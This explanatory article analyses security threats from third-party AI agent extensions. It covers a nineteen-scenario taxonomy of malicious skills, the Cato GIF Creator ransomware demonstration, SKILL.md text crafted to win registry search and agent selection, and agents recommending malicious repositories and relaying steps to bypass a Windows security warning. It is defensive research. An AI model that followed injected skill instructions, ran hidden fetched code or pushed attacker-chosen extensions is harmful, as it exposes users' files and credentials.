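# Threat taxonomies for third-party agent extensions: malicious skills, poisoned marketplaces and approval that persists

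## What is an agent extension?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and use the network for a user. The model itself only produces text. A separate program, the runtime, turns some of that text into actions. It also hosts the agent, loads the add-ons the user has installed and determines which actions need the user's confirmation. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two runtimes that programmers use to write and change software.

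An agent extension is any third-party add-on that gives an agent new instructions, tools or code. Three kinds have seen wide use. ChatGPT plug-ins (2023–2024) let OpenAI's chatbot call outside web services. MCP servers are programs that offer an agent tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Skills, the newest kind, are folders built around a file of written instructions. Some skills reach users through their employer. The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms* describes a central hub from which administrators push skills to everyone in an organisation. Others come from a marketplace, a public site or registry where strangers publish extensions and users or agents install them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* compares skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, to an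 app store.

A third-party extension works inside an agent that may already have access to the user's files and accounts. Unlike ordinary software, a skill can do damage through its prose as well as its code, because the agent treats that prose as instructions.

### A skill that processes PDFs

The official description of the format, Agent Skills' *Specification*, uses a harmless example: a skill named pdf-processing, which extracts text from PDF files, fills in forms and merges documents. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a security analysis from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, work through a similar one. Combined, the two give a folder like this:

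```
pdf-processing/
├── SKILL.md        instructions for the agent (required)
├── scripts/        extract.py and merge.py
├── references/     FORMS.md, a guide to filling in forms
└── assets/         templates and other static files
```

SKILL.md has two parts, a short header and a body. The header holds labelled fields, of which only two are required: a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The Agent Skills specification imposes no format on the body. In the example by Li and colleagues, the body directs the agent to extract a PDF's contents with the bundled script, and to download the PDF first if it is on the network. It also allows the agent to read any PDF in the current working directory. These instructions are only guidance for the model, although they resemble a list of permissions. No mechanism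 checks that the body keeps to the purpose given in the description.

The agent loads the folder in three steps. At startup, the runtime places the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything. This takes up about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If the user then asks for the tables in an annual report, the model matches the request to the description of pdf-processing, and the agent reads the whole body of SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. Finally, the agent uses the other files only when the task requires them. It opens the guide to forms if there is a form to fill in, and runs the extraction script if there is text to extract.

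This arrangement saves tokens. A hundred skills take up roughly 10,000 tokens at startup, while loading a hundred full-length bodies could take 500,000. But the model must then choose a skill from its name and description alone. Li and colleagues write this choice as a function *r*(*q*, *m*), where *q* is the user's request and *m* is the skill's name and description. The value is 1 if the model finds the skill applicable and 0 otherwise. The model relies on its own reading of *m* and has no registry of verified skills to consult. The skill's author therefore writes everything the model knows about the skill at that moment. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that the author controls both operands of the decision, but in their own notation *q* comes from the user.

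Unlike the other files, a script can be used without being read. The agent issues a command to run extract.py, the computer runs the program, and the output returns to the agent as text. Li and colleagues, drawing on Anthropic's documentation, write that the source code never enters the model's context window, which is the text available to the model. The specification is less strict. It includes scripts among the files that an agent loads when required, and it does not prevent an agent from reading extract.py first. Normally the agent has no reason to, because the task requires only the tables and reading the code would use up context. If the script also copied the report to an outside address, the agent would still receive its tables and would see no sign of the copy.

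### Instructions and data in the same text

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. With extensions, it takes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the author, or someone who has tampered with the package, writes the instructions into the extension itself. In indirect prompt injection, the extension is not malicious but retrieves the instructions from somewhere else. For example, the body of the PDF skill might contain a directive unrelated to PDFs, or the skill might extract text from an invoice in which a third party has hidden an instruction to AI agents.

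Older software defends well against a similar problem by separating commands from data. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the query and the customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as a value whatever it contains. If someone types a database command into the name field, the search fails. Li and colleagues use this comparison to show that skills lack such a separation. The skill author's instructions and the text the skill retrieves are both natural language in the same context, and the skill format defines no marker to tell them apart. A runtime therefore has no formal basis for refusing to treat a sentence from the invoice as an instruction.

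Malicious instructions are harder to detect in a skill's instruction file than in a retrieved document such as an invoice. A filter can flag an invoice that contains instructions to an agent, because an invoice normally has none. SKILL.md consists entirely of instructions, so the filter would have to judge whether each one serves the skill's purpose. The only official statement of that purpose is a description of at most 1,024 characters, written by the same author as the instructions.

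Not every injection succeeds. A model may not follow an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and Li and colleagues report that behaviour varies between models under identical attacks. Protection then depends on how the model responds in each case, whereas the database applies a rule.

### Plug-ins, MCP servers and skills compared

The two earlier mechanisms were stricter than skills. A ChatGPT plug-in came with a manifest, a machine-readable list of the operations it offered and the inputs each one accepted. ChatGPT used this list to send requests to the provider's server. The design was safe in several respects but unpopular. Authors had to know how to program and run a web service, and the manifest could not describe a procedure with many steps. OpenAI stopped new plug-in conversations on 19 March 2024 and closed the system on 9 April.

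MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, reduced the number of integrations needed to connect applications to tools. Connecting five applications to twenty tools used to take up to a hundred separate integrations. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs to support MCP only once. Skills followed in October 2025 and removed most of the remaining work for authors, who can publish a skill as a single text file with a name and a description.

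Li and colleagues grade the three mechanisms on nine dimensions. "Mitigated" means the design itself prevents the exposure. "Partially exposed" means a limit exists but works only if the client (the software on the user's side) behaves correctly. "Exposed" means nothing enforces a limit. "Critically exposed" means the design makes the exposure worse, for instance by hiding it from the user or making it the default. Five of the nine dimensions matter most for what third-party extensions can do.

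| | ChatGPT plug-ins | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the instructions | Manifest with typed operations (mitigated) | Typed tools, with prose descriptions that the model reads (partially exposed) | Free prose (exposed) |
| Binding declaration of capabilities | Complete list; the model cannot reach anything else (mitigated) | Lists the tools, but not the files or network resources the server itself uses (partially exposed) | Only name and description required (exposed) |
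| Duration of trust | One conversation (mitigated) | From installation onwards; the client decides whether to ask again (exposed) | From installation onwards, across sessions and changes of content (critically exposed) |
| Place of execution | Provider's servers (mitigated) | Remote server or user's machine (partially exposed to exposed) | Managed environment or user's machine (partially exposed to exposed) |
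| Review before publication | Compulsory, automated and human (mitigated) | None required (exposed) | None required by the major community marketplaces (exposed) |

The grades are one research group's judgement, and those in the plug-in column look somewhat too favourable. The column's entry on compulsory review relies on a write-up by a company, CustomGPT. Li and colleagues also grade plug-ins as "mitigated" on the separation of instructions from data, because a plug-in's response could not add to the operations available to the model. That limits what an injected instruction could achieve, but the model still had to read the response containing it, and a user could have several plug-ins switched on in the same conversation.

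For skills, the current Agent Skills specification bears out the first two rows. The body is free text. Among the optional fields, one has space for a remark that a skill needs internet access, but no field lists the files it will read or the addresses it will contact. Another, allowed-tools, names tools that are "pre-approved to run"; the specification marks it as experimental and warns that support may vary. (Li and colleagues mention a further optional field, for running a skill in a separate context, which the current list does not contain.)

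The specification has no rule on who approves a skill, how long the approval lasts, or which version it covers, and a version number can appear only as free-form metadata. Li and colleagues class lasting trust from a single approval as a property of the specification, but their evidence is Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and a report by the security company Cato Networks. The specification permits such trust without requiring it, so a runtime that asked for approval again after every change would still conform. The difference between what a user believes they approved and what the skill can then do, which Li and colleagues call the consent gap, therefore depends partly on how each runtime is designed.

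Where a skill runs also varies in practice. When a developer uses a skill through Anthropic's API, it runs in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine. Under Claude Code, the same skill runs with the user's full local privileges unless the user turns on the isolation modes that Claude Code has since added. OpenAI's API supports both hosted and local containers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI upgrades Responses API with features built specifically for long-running AI agents*. How much of a computer a skill can reach therefore depends on the runtime. The specification sets no conditions for publication. The validation tool it recommends checks the header and the naming rules, and a skill can pass that check regardless of what its instructions or scripts do.

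The columns for MCP and skills have also begun to overlap. On 24 November 2026 Anthropic released a public test version of "Skills over MCP", which lets an MCP server supply skills along with its tools. ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (2026) reports that these skills update with the server and need no separate installation, and that the feature is on by default in Anthropic's individual paid plans. Such a server delivers free prose as well as typed tools, so MCP's better grade in the first row no longer applies to it.

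### Release, governance and size

Anthropic released the skill format on 16 October 2025 and published it as an open standard on 18 December, according to the dates on its article *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). Other companies adopted it within days. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the code editors Cursor and VS Code on the format's homepage on 19 December, and OpenAI's Codex appeared there a day later.

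The skill format now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up in December 2025. MCP has belonged to the foundation since it began. Li and colleagues imply that the foundation received the skill format at about the same time, but the foundation's announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) says Anthropic donated it on 22 October 2026. The announcement mentions no change to the format and no new security requirement.

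IT之家's *AI 智能体的“说明书”转为社区共治*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, gives Anthropic's latest figures on size, which date from the same donation: about 1 million public skills, some 280 million installations, and more than 70 agent platforms that support the format. The skill and installation totals cover all public skills, not one marketplace, and the report does not explain how Anthropic counted. The installation figure is not a count of users, since one person can install dozens of skills. Earlier in the year, Li and colleagues put the community marketplaces at hundreds of thousands of packages, which is consistent with Anthropic's higher figure if growth continued. For MCP, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* gives just over 10,000 active public servers in December 2025, about one for every hundred skills today. Much of that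 difference is probably due to the effort involved, since an MCP server is a working program and a skill can be a page of text.

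## How are the threats sorted into layers?

The comparison of plug-ins, MCP servers and skills rates each mechanism as a whole. Li and colleagues provide a taxonomy of individual attacks, with seven categories and nineteen scenarios across three attack layers. It deals with skills, although some of the scenarios closely resemble attacks involving MCP servers. The group worked from the published specification, the runtimes' documentation, disclosed incidents and other people's measurements, and ran no attacks of its own, so the taxonomy depends on the quality of those sources.

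### The attacker and the exclusions

The attacker in this scheme is someone who controls what a skill contains. This can be the skill's author, who decides everything in its instructions and scripts. It can also be an outsider who steals the author's login or takes over the skill's repository, gaining the same control over a skill that people already trust.

Li and colleagues leave out attacks on the model itself, including jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model break its own rules) and attempts to extract a model's training data or find out whether a particular text was part of it. These attacks work even on models without extensions, and research on them does not address who publishes a skill or what an approval covers. The taxonomy also excludes honest mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong folder while following a well-meant skill may do serious damage, but there is no attacker.

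Taken literally, this definition is narrower than the list of scenarios. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls the retrieved text, not the skill. In two other scenarios, the attacker needs to control only a software package that a skill's script downloads. In practice, the taxonomy covers anyone who controls something a skill draws on, a much larger group than those who can edit the skill.

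### Four phases and three layers

Li and colleagues follow a skill through four phases. For pdf-processing, the author writes SKILL.md and the scripts (creation) and uploads the folder to a marketplace (distribution). A user then installs and approves it (deployment), and the agent loads it to process an annual report (execution). Problems from earlier phases carry over into later ones. If someone slips a harmful line into extract.py during creation, the marketplace distributes it, the user approves it and the agent runs it. The current version of the paper treats the phases as a cycle, because copies of a skill can stay in circulation after a marketplace removes the original.

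The three layers divide the threats by the stage an attack has reached:

- Layer 1, delivery and trust, contains supply chain compromise (T1), in which a malicious skill reaches users, and consent abuse (T2), which exploits the approval they give.
- Layer 2, attack at runtime, contains prompt injection (T3), code execution (T4) and data exfiltration (T5), the covert transfer of data to an outsider.
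- Layer 3, persistent and lateral impact, contains persistence (T6), in which the effects outlast the session, and multi-agent propagation (T7), in which they spread to other agents.

A threat can be introduced in a different phase from the one its layer suggests. A harmful script belongs to layer 2 because it does its damage at runtime, but its author plants it at creation. All fourteen scenarios outside supply chain compromise involve the execution phase, and only one of them, the consent gap, also involves deployment, when the user approves the skill.

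The phase labels are also a poor guide to when someone could first notice a threat. Li and colleagues assign all three kinds of data exfiltration only to the execution phase. But a skill that collects passwords often contains the instruction to do so when its author publishes it, and a careful reviewer could find it then.

### How Li and colleagues built the taxonomy

The group first collected every attack pattern it could find in published research, security advisories, empirical studies and CVE records (the public register of known software flaws). It then examined the architecture of skills to work out which attacks the design would permit. Finally, it merged the two lists. It kept an attack that nobody had yet observed if the attack followed directly from a documented property of the design, and it assigned a structural cause to each observed attack.

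The categories are meant to separate attacks by vector (the route an attack takes) rather than by consequence. This is useful because the same defence can stop both ransomware and password theft if they arrive in a bundled script, even though they affect the victim very differently. Li and colleagues apply the idea carefully in places. They separate the theft of password files from the theft of environment variables (settings passed to running programs, which often include secret keys) because reading a file leaves a trace in the file system and reading a variable does not.

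The categories do not follow this principle throughout, since data exfiltration is a consequence and persistence arguably is too. They also overlap. A bundled script that steals passwords fits both "malicious script" (T4.1), whose definition mentions credential theft, and "credential harvesting" (T5.1). This example contradicts the first version of the paper, which described the categories as orthogonal, meaning that they do not overlap. The scenarios work better as labels, several of which can apply to one attack, than as mutually exclusive categories.

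### The nineteen scenarios

Besides the phase, each scenario has three annotations. The first is its origin. "Specification" means the exposure follows from the skill format. "Implementation" means it depends on choices the format leaves to each runtime. "Ecosystem" means it comes from marketplaces, repositories or public registries of software packages.

The second annotation grades the public evidence as M, D or A. Judging by the sources cited for each scenario, M seems to mean several independent sources, D a documented case or demonstration with thinner support, and A an inference from the design or from attacks on similar systems. The boundaries are not sharp. The taxonomy's entries for repository hijacking and environment variable harvesting both rely on SafeDep, the security company that identified these dangers, but the first is graded D and the second A. An M does not mean that criminals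 use the method, because demonstrations by researchers also count as evidence.

The third annotation concerns the remedy. "Incremental" means better tools, marketplace rules or runtimes can reduce the threat without changing the format. "Specification change" means the format would have to be reformed, and "open" means no adequate solution is known.

| Scenario | What happens | Phase | Origin | Evidence | Remedy |
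|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1: delivery and trust** | | | | | |
| T1.1 Typosquatting | A malicious skill has a name easily mistaken for that of a popular one | Distribution | Ecosystem | M | Incremental |
| T1.2 Ranking manipulation | Fake downloads or ratings lift a malicious skill above honest ones | Distribution | Ecosystem | M | Incremental |
| T1.3 Repository hijacking | An attacker takes over a trusted skill's repository and sends out a harmful update | Distribution | Ecosystem | D | Incremental |
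| T1.4 Hallucinated package | A skill requests a software package whose name a language model invented, and an attacker registers that name | Creation, distribution | Ecosystem | D | Incremental |
| T1.5 Post-takedown replication | A marketplace removes a malicious skill, but copies survive elsewhere | Distribution | Ecosystem | D | Open |
| T2.1 Consent gap | One approval opens the agent's whole action space to the skill, far beyond its declared scope | Deployment, execution | Specification | M | Specification change |
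| T2.2 Post-installation modification | The skill changes after approval, and the old approval still applies | Distribution, execution | Specification | D | Specification change |
| T2.3 Unenforced declaration | A skill lists the few tools it needs, but some runtimes ignore the list | Creation, execution | Specification | A | Specification change |
| **Layer 2: attack at runtime** | | | | | |
| T3.1 Direct injection | The author writes harmful instructions into SKILL.md | Creation, execution | Specification | M | Open |
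| T3.2 Indirect injection | The skill retrieves a page or document in which someone has hidden instructions | Execution | Specification | M | Incremental |
| T4.1 Malicious script | A script in the package runs harmful commands | Creation, execution | Implementation | M | Incremental |
| T4.2 Deferred dependency | A script downloads another package without fixing the version, and an attacker later publishes a harmful one | Creation, execution | Ecosystem | D | Incremental |
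| T4.3 Remote code fetch | The skill's instructions make the agent download code from an outside address and run it | Creation, execution | Specification | D | Specification change |
| T5.1 Credential harvesting | The skill makes the agent collect passwords, keys or wallet data and send them out | Execution | Implementation | M | Specification change |
| T5.2 Environment variable harvesting | A script reads secrets from environment variables and sends them out | Execution | Implementation | A | Specification change |
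| T5.3 Codebase exfiltration | The skill sends out a software project's entire code without any visible sign | Execution | Implementation | D | Specification change |
| **Layer 3: persistent and lateral impact** | | | | | |
| T6.1 Memory file poisoning | The skill writes instructions into files that the agent reads in later sessions | Execution | Implementation | D | Incremental |
| T6.2 Configuration injection | The skill alters the agent's settings, for example to approve dangerous actions in advance | Execution | Implementation | M | Incremental |
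| T7.1 Prompt infection | A compromised agent passes harmful instructions to the agents it works with | Execution | Specification | A | Specification change |

### Where the threats originate and what would reduce them

Of the nineteen scenarios, seven originate in the specification, six in implementations and six in the ecosystem. Nine can be fixed incrementally, eight need a change to the specification and two remain open.

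| Origin | Incremental | Specification change | Open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 (T3.2) | 5 (T2.1, T2.2, T2.3, T4.3, T7.1) | 1 (T3.1) | 7 |
| Implementation | 3 (T4.1, T6.1, T6.2) | 3 (T5.1, T5.2, T5.3) | 0 | 6 |
| Ecosystem | 5 (T1.1 to T1.4, T4.2) | 0 | 1 (T1.5) | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the threats hardest to reduce are concentrated among those that follow from the specification. Six of the seven specification threats lack an incremental remedy, compared with three of the six implementation threats and one of the six ecosystem threats. A problem that the format creates will usually need a change to the format, so part of this pattern follows from the definitions, and the exceptions are more informative.

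Indirect injection originates in the specification, but a runtime can partly mitigate it by treating everything a skill retrieves as untrusted and filtering it first. Direct injection remains open because a filter has no adequate standard for judging the instructions in SKILL.md. Post-takedown replication also remains open because the format has no mechanism for recalling copies already installed.

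Data exfiltration is the oddest case because Li and colleagues label all three scenarios as implementation matters, yet hold that the remedy lies in the specification. These positions are compatible. Whether a skill can reach a user's passwords depends on the runtime, which may or may not sandbox it. But a skill that deploys software may legitimately need to read a key and contact a server. According to the first version of the paper, a monitor cannot reliably distinguish such a transfer from theft unless the skill has declared which files and addresses it needs, and the format has no binding way to declare them.

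That argument also applies to malicious scripts. According to the same version, a sandbox suited to each skill would also require a declaration of what the skill needs, yet the current table gives malicious scripts an incremental remedy. A runtime that denied network access by default would hinder password theft as well as ransomware, though it would also restrict some legitimate skills. Either data exfiltration should be labelled "incremental" too, or the label for malicious scripts is too optimistic.

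The line between specification and implementation is also debatable for consent abuse. The format leaves the duration and version of an approval to the runtime, which makes them implementation matters under the taxonomy's own definition. If the consent gap and post-installation modification were reclassified accordingly, five scenarios would originate in the specification and eight in implementations. It would also be debatable whether the remedy for post-installation modification belongs in the specification. The first version of the paper recommends an interim measure that needs no new specification, in which the runtime asks for approval again when a skill's content has changed beyond a set threshold. There is still a sound argument for changing the specification, because without a common rule on approval, runtime developers can choose whatever is convenient, and some users would be left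 unprotected. But that argument concerns the best place for a remedy and does not show that the format caused the problem.

The evidence is strongest for the threats that are easiest to remedy. Eight scenarios are graded M, eight D and three A. Of the nine threats with an incremental remedy, five are graded M and four D. Of the eight that would need a specification change, only two are graded M, and these eight include all three graded A. The case for reforming the format therefore relies more on reasoning about the design than the case for better tools and marketplaces does. The case for reform could still be right, because a flaw in a design can be evident before anyone exploits it.

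### One case, classified step by step

In December 2025 the security company Cato Networks showed that a skill for making animated GIFs could run MedusaLocker, a real ransomware program that encrypts a victim's files. *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes this as a researchers' demonstration in a controlled test environment and reports no outside victims. The taxonomy's summary refers to "users" who approved the skill, which could give the impression that there were real victims.

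Cherny, a researcher at Cato, and her colleagues added a small function to GIF Creator, an open-source skill published by Anthropic. The function appeared to tidy up the finished image, but it also downloaded and executed an external script when the skill ran. In Claude's strictest security mode, the user could inspect the skill's main script before approving it. That script looked harmless, and the downloaded one never appeared on screen. The downloaded script fetched ransomware, which encrypted the files on the test machine without further prompt or warning.

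Each layer of the taxonomy can be applied to the case in turn.

1. **Delivery:** No supply chain scenario applies, because the researchers installed their own copy. Cherny expects that a criminal could spread such a skill through public repositories or social media, but the test did not include this step. A copy published under a name close to that of Anthropic's skill would count as typosquatting (T1.1).

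2. **Consent:** The user approved a skill that makes GIFs, and the approval also covered a download and the encryption of files. This is the consent gap (T2.1). Post-installation modification (T2.2) does not apply, since the researchers altered the skill before anyone approved it.

3. **Attack at runtime:** Li and colleagues file the case under malicious script (T4.1), because the harmful function was part of the package. Direct injection (T3.1) does not fit, as the reported change was to the code and not to the instructions in SKILL.md. Nor does data exfiltration. The ransomware made the files unusable, and Cherny does not report that any data left the machine.

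4. **Lasting effects:** The encrypted files stay encrypted, but the taxonomy reserves persistence (T6) for changes to the agent's own instruction and settings files. No second agent took part, so multi-agent propagation (T7) does not apply either.

The third step does not clearly fit remote code fetch (T4.3). The ransomware was not in the package, and Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) stresses that Claude reviewed the code it could see and had no view of what the skill downloaded later. This is the main danger of T4.3, in which the reviewed file contains a request for code that the attacker can change at any time. But as the table words it, T4.3 applies when the written instructions tell the agent to download something, and here the script downloaded the code without the agent's involvement.

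That small difference changes all three annotations. The demonstration is classed as a malicious script, which puts it under an implementation problem with an M for evidence and an incremental remedy. If it were classed as a remote code fetch, it would fall under a specification problem with a D for evidence, and the remedy would be to change the specification. Yet a sandbox without network access would have prevented the download in both cases, so for an attack that combines the two, the labels reflect where the taxonomy draws its boundary more than which defences are available.

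The demonstration also shows that agents sometimes do read scripts before running them. Claude examined the bundled script, but this did not help. Reading a program beforehand gives only limited protection if the program can fetch new code while it runs.

Cato reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025, two weeks after the release of skills. Anthropic answered that skills are meant to execute code, that users receive a warning first, and that "it is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills". Cherny accepts that skills must be able to run code. She objects to how far the first approval extends, because a user who has seen only part of the code cannot judge the rest. Cato sells network security and has a commercial interest in such findings, but Anthropic does not dispute the technical account in the reply Cherny quotes. The two sides disagree about whether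 a general warning makes the user responsible for what the software did.

### What changed between the versions

The taxonomy has grown from seventeen scenarios and five incidents in its first version to nineteen scenarios and seven incidents in the current one. Li and colleagues added post-takedown replication (T1.5), unenforced declaration (T2.3), and the annotations for origin, evidence and remedy. They also moved the origin of post-installation modification from deployment to distribution, which makes sense because a changed skill reaches the user through the same channel as the original.

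A change in the abstract matters more for the question of marketplace review. Both versions list three structural causes of the most severe threats. In the earlier version, one of these was the lack of mandatory security review in marketplaces. The current version replaces it with capability declarations that the specification does not enforce. Both versions include the other two causes, which are the missing boundary between data and instructions and the single approval that persists.

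The new scenario T2.3 illustrates this cause. A skill's author can use the optional field allowed-tools to list a small set of tools. Claude Code uses the field when authorising tool use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it. A company might test a skill in Claude Code and deploy it in an agent built with the SDK, where the restriction has no effect. The declaration would then be worse than none, because it would give the company false confidence.

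Missing review fits poorly into the current list of three causes. The abstract states that none of the three can be addressed by incremental measures alone, but a marketplace could introduce compulsory review without changing the skill format. The annotations also support this objection, because they attribute typosquatting, ranking manipulation and the other three supply chain threats to the ecosystem, and four of those five have an incremental remedy.

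Review still matters. The introduction to the current version continues to list distribution without mandatory review among the structural properties behind the incidents, so the paper is not entirely consistent. The most defensible reading is that missing review helps malicious skills reach users, while the format and the runtime determine what those skills can do afterwards. The new cause also makes review harder, because a reviewer who finds that a skill contacts an outside server has no binding declaration to compare this with and must guess whether the skill needs the connection.

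### How well the taxonomy fits the incidents

Li and colleagues map seven documented incidents onto the taxonomy. The incidents involve eleven of the nineteen scenarios, and none requires a new category. In the first version, they called the taxonomy complete with respect to publicly documented threats, based on five incidents. This was a weak test because the group had drawn many of its scenarios from the same public record as the incidents, which made a good fit likely.

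The revision added post-takedown replication to the taxonomy, citing evidence from a July 2026 campaign in which copies of malicious skills remained available after the originals were removed. The new scenario fit within the existing seven categories. The categories therefore seem fairly stable, but a complete list of scenarios can become incomplete within months.

Eight scenarios remain without a known incident. Some have other evidence, such as demonstrations or surveys. The lack of an incident may only mean that nobody noticed or reported an attack. For example, when the security company Mitiga demonstrated codebase exfiltration, the audit log stayed empty, so a real victim might have nothing to report.

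Multi-agent propagation has the least evidence, and no documented case involves a skill. Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that harmful instructions can pass from one language model to another, and Li and colleagues infer from this that a skill could start such a chain. The inference is reasonable, since an agent under a skill's control can still write to other agents. Li and colleagues propose that each agent treat messages from other agents as untrusted, but this would require the makers of different agent systems to cooperate. A new version of the skill specification could not achieve that alone, so even the label "specification change" understates the work involved.

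## How do malicious extensions reach users?

A malicious skill does nothing until someone installs it, so its author has to make it look trustworthy. Few users read a skill's code and instructions closely. Most judge it by its name, publisher, popularity and past record, and an attacker can fake or steal each of these. Agents have also begun to search for and choose extensions, relying on text that the extensions' authors wrote.

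### Names and publishers

Typosquatting (T1.1) exploits careless reading. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent, and ClawHub is its marketplace. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), a security company's audit of that marketplace, lists 28 skills named after ClawHub's own command-line tool, some with a letter doubled or added. (The heading above the list gives 29.)

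Attackers can imitate a publisher in the same way. The registry skills.sh identifies a skill by organisation, repository and skill name, so the organisation's name seems to show who published it. But the organisation is only an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, and anyone can register a name that is still free. An attacker can register a name that resembles a publisher's, which is called squatting a publisher scope, and keep the familiar skill names under it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who registered "getpaperclipai" to imitate "paperclipai", the publisher of the popular AI tool Paperclip.

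FakeGit was a campaign of roughly 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. It also impersonated individual developers. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026), one account's username differed from a known developer's by a single character, and its profile closely copied the developer's.

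With hallucinated packages (T1.4), the attacker registers a package name that a language model invented while helping to write a skill. The next time the skill runs, the computer downloads the attacker's package. The attacker doesn't alter the skill, so trusting its honest author doesn't protect the user. Li and colleagues cite the company Aikido Security, which found skills that called such packages, and say that attackers later registered the names.

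### Popularity, takeovers and altered copies

Download counts, ratings and stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) are weak evidence of quality because automated accounts can produce them. Li and colleagues cite two security companies. Mitiga observed automated accounts downloading malicious skills in bulk and leaving good reviews, and Authmind recorded a malicious skill that reached first place in its category. Attackers can also advertise. The security company AIR promoted a fake skill of its own through a marketplace and an Instagram advertisement. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, a count that The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* treats with some caution.

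In repository hijacking (T1.3), the attacker doesn't have to persuade users to install anything new, because existing users receive the harmful files as a routine update. Li and colleagues had little evidence of this for skills when they wrote their taxonomy, and they relied largely on older attacks against npm and PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. AIR has since reported a closer case, a campaign it calls TrojanPony, in which an attacker used an access token stolen from a developer, Akagi201, to plant malicious files in 20 genuine repositories. It is unclear how many of the 20 contained skills.

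Instead of breaking in, an attacker can copy a popular open-source skill, add a hidden program and publish the result as an improvement. The copy still does what the original does, so the user has little reason to suspect it. Cato's demonstration with GIF Creator and most of TrojanPony relied on this method. The taxonomy has no separate scenario for such copies. Typosquatting comes closest, but a name such as "ponytail-improved" does not depend on a typing error. Users choose the skill because it is openly offered as a different version of ponytail.

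### Persuading the agent

When an agent looks for a skill in a registry, the registry's search ranks the candidates and the agent picks one. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested whether an attacker can influence both steps by changing only the text of SKILL.md. They altered copies of 100 real skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts), and did not upload the altered versions.

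An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A registry can rank skills by how closely their lists match the query's. In the search experiment, Saha and colleagues added about 20 tokens to the end of each SKILL.md, roughly 1% of the average file's length. A program tried many possible additions and kept those that brought the skill's list closest to that of a query such as "travel".

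With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86.14% of cases (the "pairwise win rate"), and its score rose by 16.4% on average. Both figures compare the skill with its own earlier version, not with its competitors. A second test ranked the altered skill against the 20 leading skills in its category. It reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%, compared with 50% and 15% for a skill placed at random among twenty.

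The attack depended on knowing the registry's embedding model. Tuning the additions with the same search method on two smaller open models instead got the skills into OpenAI's top ten only about half the time, no better than chance. Saha and colleagues call these transferred attacks "weaker but still meaningful", but their ranking figures support this only for additions tuned with full access to the open models' internals, which reached the top ten in 60–62% of cases.

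Marketplaces also take popularity into account. To imitate ClawHub's ranking, Saha and colleagues used the score

*S*(*s*, *q*) = *S*_lex(*s*, *q*) + *S*_vec(*s*, *q*) + 0.08 log(1 + *d*)

where *s* is the skill, *q* the query and *d* the number of downloads. *S*_lex measures matching words and *S*_vec measures closeness in meaning. With 579 downloads, the average for ClawHub skills, the altered versions beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. In a test on newly published skills, where the attacker had no downloads at all, they won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the genuine skills had gathered downloads in the meantime. The formula also indicates how much fake downloads are worth. Because of the logarithm, going from 0 to 9 downloads raises the score as much as going from 99 to 999, so the first few fakes help most.

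To test the selection step, the researchers offered an agent two skills with the same function. One skill's description had an extra sentence of one of four kinds: an exaggeration of its abilities, an instruction to prefer it, a claim of recent maintenance or an assurance of safety. Four models each made 2,000 choices (100 skills, four kinds of sentence and five user requests per skill). On average, they chose the altered skill 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. All four favoured it, and Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B chose it more than 80% of the time. The researchers did not test a neutral extra sentence, so the models may partly have preferred a longer description. An agent searching a real registry would also see more than two candidates.

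Multiplying the two results does not give an overall success rate, because each experiment started afresh. *MetaCascade* (2026), a later study of attacks through skill metadata, uses a stricter test, counting a success only if the same malicious skill enters the candidate list and the agent then selects it.

Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT have all found malicious repositories from the real FakeGit campaign without receiving a link, according to Island's *AgentBaiting how 800 fake AI skills and MCP servers delivered malware*. Island is the security company that investigated the campaign. Help Net Security describes some of the tests. When asked for a free MCP server for Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious repository as their first choice. When asked for a "cinematic prompt" skill, Claude Code recommended a legitimate one but also passed on the malicious one's installation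 steps, which included clicking past a Windows security warning. In other runs, it examined the same repository more closely and refused to recommend it. These individual runs don't establish a failure rate, but they show that the same agent can respond differently to the same request.

In these tests, the user still had to carry out the installation. The agent made the attacker's instructions look like its own advice, and a careful user who would distrust an unknown web page may be less wary of advice from their own assistant.

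### ClawHavoc: one campaign, several counts

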